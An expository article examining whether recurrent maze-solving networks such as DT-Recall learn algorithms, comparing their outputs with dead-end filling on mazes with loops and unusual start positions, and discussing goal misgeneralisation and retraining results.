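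In a weak sense the conclusion is true of any recurrent network, since applying one block repeatedly is already a procedure. More specific claims are worth testing, and three of them are easy to confuse:

- The network gives the same answers as a known algorithm, including the same wrong answers. Knutson and colleagues call this emulating the algorithm.
- The network goes through the same intermediate steps as the algorithm.
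- The network is correct on every maze of a stated kind.

A network could emulate a faulty algorithm perfectly and so get many mazes wrong. Correct answers also don't show how a network works, because many algorithms find the same route through a perfect maze, which is one without loops. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), a paper on transformers that can change the order of their layers, uses 7.2 million such mazes with 8 × 8 lattice points and writes out five solution procedures for each: breadth-first search, depth-first search, A*, a breadth-first search from both ends, and dead-end filling. All five end with the same route.

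Testing also cannot prove that a network solves every maze correctly. A perfect score on 100 mazes rules out a failure rate above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and only for mazes of that size and kind. Knutson and colleagues nevertheless set a high standard, taking learning an algorithm to mean learning "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems".

### Dead-end filling

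DT-Recall's behaviour best matches dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly fills every open cell with fewer than two open neighbours, except the start and goal. It stops when there are no cells left to fill, and the cells still open are its answer.

Here is a 5 × 5 maze with start S and goal E. Walls are #, open cells are dots, and filled cells are x.

```
Maze       Round 1    Round 2    Round 6
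S....      S...x      S..xx      S..xx
##.##      ##.##      ##.##      ##.##
.....      .....      .....      xx...
.###.      .###.      .###.      x###.
...#E      ..x#E      .xx#E      xxx#E
```

There are two wrong branches. The one at the top right is two cells long and is filled after two rounds. The one at the bottom left is six cells long, and the algorithm fills one cell of it per round, from the tip back to the junction. After six rounds, only the nine cells of the route are left.

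Dead-end filling works on any perfect maze. Every cell on the route, apart from its ends, has two neighbours that are also on the route, so the algorithm never fills a route cell. Any wrong branch that remains has a tip with only one open neighbour, which the algorithm can fill. The rule needs only local information and never compares distances.

Now open one more wall, in the middle of the fourth row.

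```
Maze       Final answer
S....      S..xx
##.##      ##.##
.....      .....
.#.#.      .#.#.
...#E      ...#E
```

The bottom-left branch has become a loop. The shortest route is the same as before, but the algorithm fills only the two cells at the top right and then stops. Every cell on the loop has two neighbours on the loop, so none is a dead end. Its final answer contains the nine correct cells and seven wrong ones.

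The same thing happens with any loop, whether or not it touches the route. Dead-end filling is therefore correct on every perfect maze and wrong on every maze with a loop, so loops are a good test of whether a network is using it.

### Changing the mazes without making them larger

Earlier studies of these networks varied only the size of the test mazes. Knutson and colleagues (first posted October 2024, revised July 2025) also varied the start position and the number of loops. They used the maze-dataset library, which stores the settings with each data set, so other researchers can see how the test mazes differ from the training mazes.

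The library's setting for loops is percolation. The generator first makes a perfect maze, then opens each remaining wall between neighbouring lattice points with probability p. A maze with m lattice points on each side has 2m(m − 1) possible links, of which m² − 1 are already open, so (m − 1)² walls remain. Opening any one of them creates a loop. The chance that a maze stays free of loops is therefore

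(1 − p)^((m − 1)²).

| Percolation p | 9 × 9 (16 walls) | 19 × 19 (81 walls) | 29 × 29 (196 walls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 44% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 19% | Almost none | Almost none |

These percentages are also the expected accuracy of dead-end filling. A fixed p has a much larger effect on large mazes, so increasing maze size at constant percolation also increases the number of loops.

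Loops also complicate the choice of start position, because opening walls removes dead ends, and a maze with many loops may have no dead end to start from. Ivanitskiy and colleagues added a way to estimate how often the generator will fail for this reason. At high percolation, the mazes that do have a valid start are a selected subset of those generated.

### Starts with several neighbours

Knutson and colleagues let the start fall on almost any lattice point instead of only at a dead end. On 100 mazes of size 9 × 9, accuracy fell from 100 to 72 per cent for DT-Recall and from 100 to 94 per cent for PI-Net, the equilibrium solver from Anil and colleagues. These mazes were no larger than the training mazes and had no loops.

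Some of the random starts must still have been dead ends, which DT-Recall handles perfectly, so its accuracy on the other starts was below 72 per cent. If one start in five was a dead end, for example, accuracy on the rest was 65 per cent. Accuracy fell steadily as the start had more open neighbours, but the share of failures stayed roughly the same in larger mazes, and extra iterations did not help.

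Many of the wrong pixels were in or right next to the start cell. Some answers were only one or two pixels off, while others lacked large parts of the route. Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes that the networks solved and those they failed.

Dead-end filling works with such starts. If S moves to the junction in the top row of the first example, the old corner start becomes a dead end, and the algorithm fills it and the cell next to it. DT-Recall therefore can't be carrying out dead-end filling exactly.

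### Did every training maze start at a dead end?

The start-position test differs from the training data only if the training mazes started at dead ends, as Knutson and colleagues report. The 2021 dataset paper describes random endpoints, and Schwarzschild (2023) repeats this in *Deep Thinking Systems*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues needed endpoint restrictions to reproduce the 2021 data, but this is not independent confirmation because the two teams share members.

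The test results also point to dead-end starts. Mazes made by depth-first search have long corridors and relatively few dead ends, so if the starts had been random, most training mazes would have had a start with several neighbours, and DT-Recall would have trained on tens of thousands of them. Bansal and colleagues' networks scored at least 99.7 per cent on new 9 × 9 mazes from the same package, which is hard to reconcile with failing more than a quarter of mazes with random starts. The simplest explanation is that nearly all starts in the package are dead ends and the published description doesn't mention it. Counting the open neighbours of each start in the released files would show whether this is correct.

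Anyone who does this should check the colours first. The dataset paper marks the start in red and the end in green, but Knutson and colleagues show a green start and a red end, so the restriction may apply to the cell the dataset paper calls the end.

### Mazes with loops

Loops caused a much larger drop. DT-Recall's accuracy fell rapidly as soon as percolation rose above zero, and PI-Net's results were nearly identical. The scoring was fair to both networks, because it accepted any shortest valid route. Running DT-Recall for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers. Dead-end filling would also stop changing its answer once it had filled every dead end.

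DT-Recall's wrong answers also looked like those of dead-end filling, with the loops still in place. To measure the similarity, Knutson and colleagues ran the network and the algorithm on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, all apparently with dead-end starts. Their answers were identical on 98.8 per cent of the mazes and differed on about 1,700.

The network's agreement with dead-end filling on loop-free mazes is weak evidence that it learned that algorithm, because any correct solver would agree there. Mazes with loops are more informative because a correct solver would give a different answer from dead-end filling. The network agreed with dead-end filling almost perfectly across the whole range of percolation values, and it is very unlikely to have reproduced that algorithm's mistakes pixel for pixel by chance.

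PI-Net's answers rarely matched those of dead-end filling exactly, but they often looked like them with some stretches missing, especially on large mazes or mazes with many loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that PI-Net learned a less accurate version of the same algorithm, but their agreement score can't confirm this, because a small gap counts the same as a completely different answer.

The table compares DT-Recall with two algorithms on the three kinds of test.

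| Test mazes | Shortest-path search | Dead-end filling | DT-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no loops, dead-end start | Correct | Correct | Correct on every maze up to 99 × 99 |
| With loops, dead-end start | Correct | Leaves the loops in | Usually leaves the loops in |
| No loops, start often has several neighbours | Correct | Correct | 72% correct at 9 × 9 |

Only the first row tests maze size, and all three have the same result there. DT-Recall differs from shortest-path search in the second row and from both algorithms in the third.

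### Evidence from intermediate steps

Matching answers do not show that the network works through the maze in the same order as dead-end filling. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the Alignment Forum about work from February 2023, looks at the order directly. Its author trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on one 33 × 33 maze, and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. The post describes the procedure roughly as follows:

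1. Give the start and goal a positive mark and every dead end a negative mark.
2. Spread both kinds of mark along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all branches but one. If any of them is positive, make the junction positive, and otherwise make it negative. Then continue along the last branch.

The author worked this out from the pictures and only later learned that a similar algorithm already had a name, so expectation is less likely to explain why they saw dead-end filling. Still, the evidence is one person's reading of one network on one maze.

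The post's version could also explain some of the failures with unusual starts. A start at a dead end has only one exit, which is always on the route, so a positive mark can safely spread out of it. If the start has three exits, the mark also spreads into two wrong corridors. This would produce errors close to the start, more errors when the start has more neighbours, and about the same failure rate at every maze size, which is what Knutson and colleagues found. This explanation would not account for the answers with large parts of the route missing, and no experiment has tested it yet.

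Other networks show a similar pattern. In *NeuralSolver* (2024), a recurrent network of a different design chooses a player's next move in a maze. Plots of its changing state, including one for a 61 × 61 maze, suggest that it works inwards from the dead ends. Etcheverry and colleagues' neural cellular automaton also sends waves back from dead ends. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a research proposal on the Alignment Forum, says that a recurrent convolutional network seems, at each step, to discard points with only one remaining neighbour, but the description is brief.

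Knutson and colleagues also cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and others, as providing "some evidence" that DT-Recall and dead-end filling agree step by step. They don't describe the experiment or give any figures, so their remark adds little to the case by itself.

A stronger test would check, across many mazes, whether the network rejects cells in the same order as dead-end filling, which removes each cell in a fixed round. The comparison would have to use the output labels, because DT-Recall's hidden state usually keeps cycling after the answer has settled. Bansal and colleagues' experiments with swapped states show that the network can recover from a wrong state, but many algorithms could do that.

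Watching the output is less informative for some other designs. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the share of valid routes produced by one recurrent maze solver rose from 24.7 to 88.7 per cent after a single update, then levelled off near 93 per cent. Most of the solving happened within that update, so a plot of successive answers can't show it.

A network can closely match an algorithm's steps and still fail on new kinds of maze. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* trained recurrent convolutional networks to follow the steps of known search methods. The networks reproduced those steps on test mazes but generalised less well than networks trained only on final answers. Their performance collapsed on mazes with a different structure, whichever search method they had learned.

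### Retraining with a few loops

The original networks had never trained on mazes with loops, so Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes that included them. The mazes stayed at 9 × 9. The team used six percolation values from 0 to 0.99, generated 100,000 mazes for each, and held back a tenth of them for validation. They retrained DT-Recall and also trained a 30-layer feed-forward network and IT-Net, a simpler equilibrium model that replaced PI-Net because PI-Net's original code was too complicated to adapt for training.

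They then tested every network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and percolation value. Raising the training percolation from 0 to just 0.01 greatly increased average accuracy across all combinations, especially for DT-Recall. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, interprets this as a switch to a different algorithm.

The change to the training data, which Knutson and colleagues describe as tiny, is larger than the figure of 0.01 suggests. By the formula above, about 15 per cent of the 90,000 training mazes, or more than 13,000, contained at least one loop. Any success on mazes with loops also raises the average, because most of the test grid has percolation above zero.

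The same change made the networks worse at extrapolating. DT-Recall trained without loops solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly, while the versions trained with loops lost accuracy as the mazes grew. Their answers were also less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match the answers to any known algorithm. If the networks did switch algorithms, the new one scaled less well.

One possible reason is that loops add a difficulty that depends on the maze's size. When a route can pass a loop on either side, the network has to work out which side is shorter, a comparison that dead-end filling doesn't involve. In a large maze, both sides can be longer than any path in a 9 × 9 maze, so the network has to compare distances that never occurred in training. It could do this without counting by sending a search wave along each side and checking which arrives first, but it would have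 to move both waves at exactly the same speed for hundreds of cells.

The training labels may also have caused trouble because, as in Maze-Hard, each label marks only one route even when a loop creates two of equal length. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* acknowledges this limitation.

Another weakness is that Knutson and colleagues tried many training settings and chose the best-performing networks as representative examples. Each point in their summary plot is also a single trained network. Several runs per setting would show how much of the decline in extrapolation is due to chance.

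### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The term comes mainly from research on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. It describes a system that remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training. In a well-known example, a program learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the far end.

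In the maze experiments, the intended goal is to mark the shortest route, and the learned goal would be to mark whatever remains after removing the dead ends. Both goals give the same result on perfect mazes, which have no loops. On a maze with a loop, DT-Recall still removes the dead ends competently, so its errors follow a regular pattern. A network that had broken down would make many kinds of errors.

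The idea fits the start-position test less well. A network that had learned to remove dead ends would solve those mazes, but DT-Recall often fails. Its errors are also irregular, so they look more like an ordinary failure on unfamiliar input than the competent pursuit of a different goal.

### The case that the network did learn an algorithm

These results do not rule out that DT-Recall learned an algorithm. The training data contained only perfect mazes, on which breadth-first search and dead-end filling always agree. Nothing in the data indicated that the task was to find the shortest route rather than the only route, so the network could not have learned from it how to handle a loop. Dead-end filling is also an algorithm, and it solves every perfect maze. Its failure on mazes with loops does not change that, just as binary search is still an algorithm even though it can give wrong answers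 on an unsorted list.

This is a good reply to the loop test. It means the failures count against the claim that DT-Recall learned to find shortest paths in general, but not against the claim that it learned a scalable method for the kind of maze it was trained on. Knutson and colleagues come close to this view when they ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

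Which method is simplest depends on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network can count a cell's open neighbours with one small window, but tracing a route back from a completed search is more complex. IT-Net, trained on the same loop-free mazes as the new DT-Recall, handled loops better than the other networks did. The training data alone therefore did not determine which method a network would learn.

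The start-position test is harder to answer. A defender could say that the training mazes never had a start with several neighbours either, so the network learned an algorithm for perfect mazes with dead-end starts. DT-Recall's results are consistent with that narrower claim. But if the defender further restricts the kind of maze after every new failure, no test could count against the claim that the network learned an algorithm.

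To avoid this, researchers can name the algorithm and the kind of maze before running the test. For example, they could claim that DT-Recall gives the same answers as dead-end filling on mazes with a dead-end start. This held for 98.8 per cent of the mazes tested. They could also claim that DT-Recall carries out dead-end filling on perfect mazes, but this fails on 9 × 9 mazes when the start can have a second neighbour.
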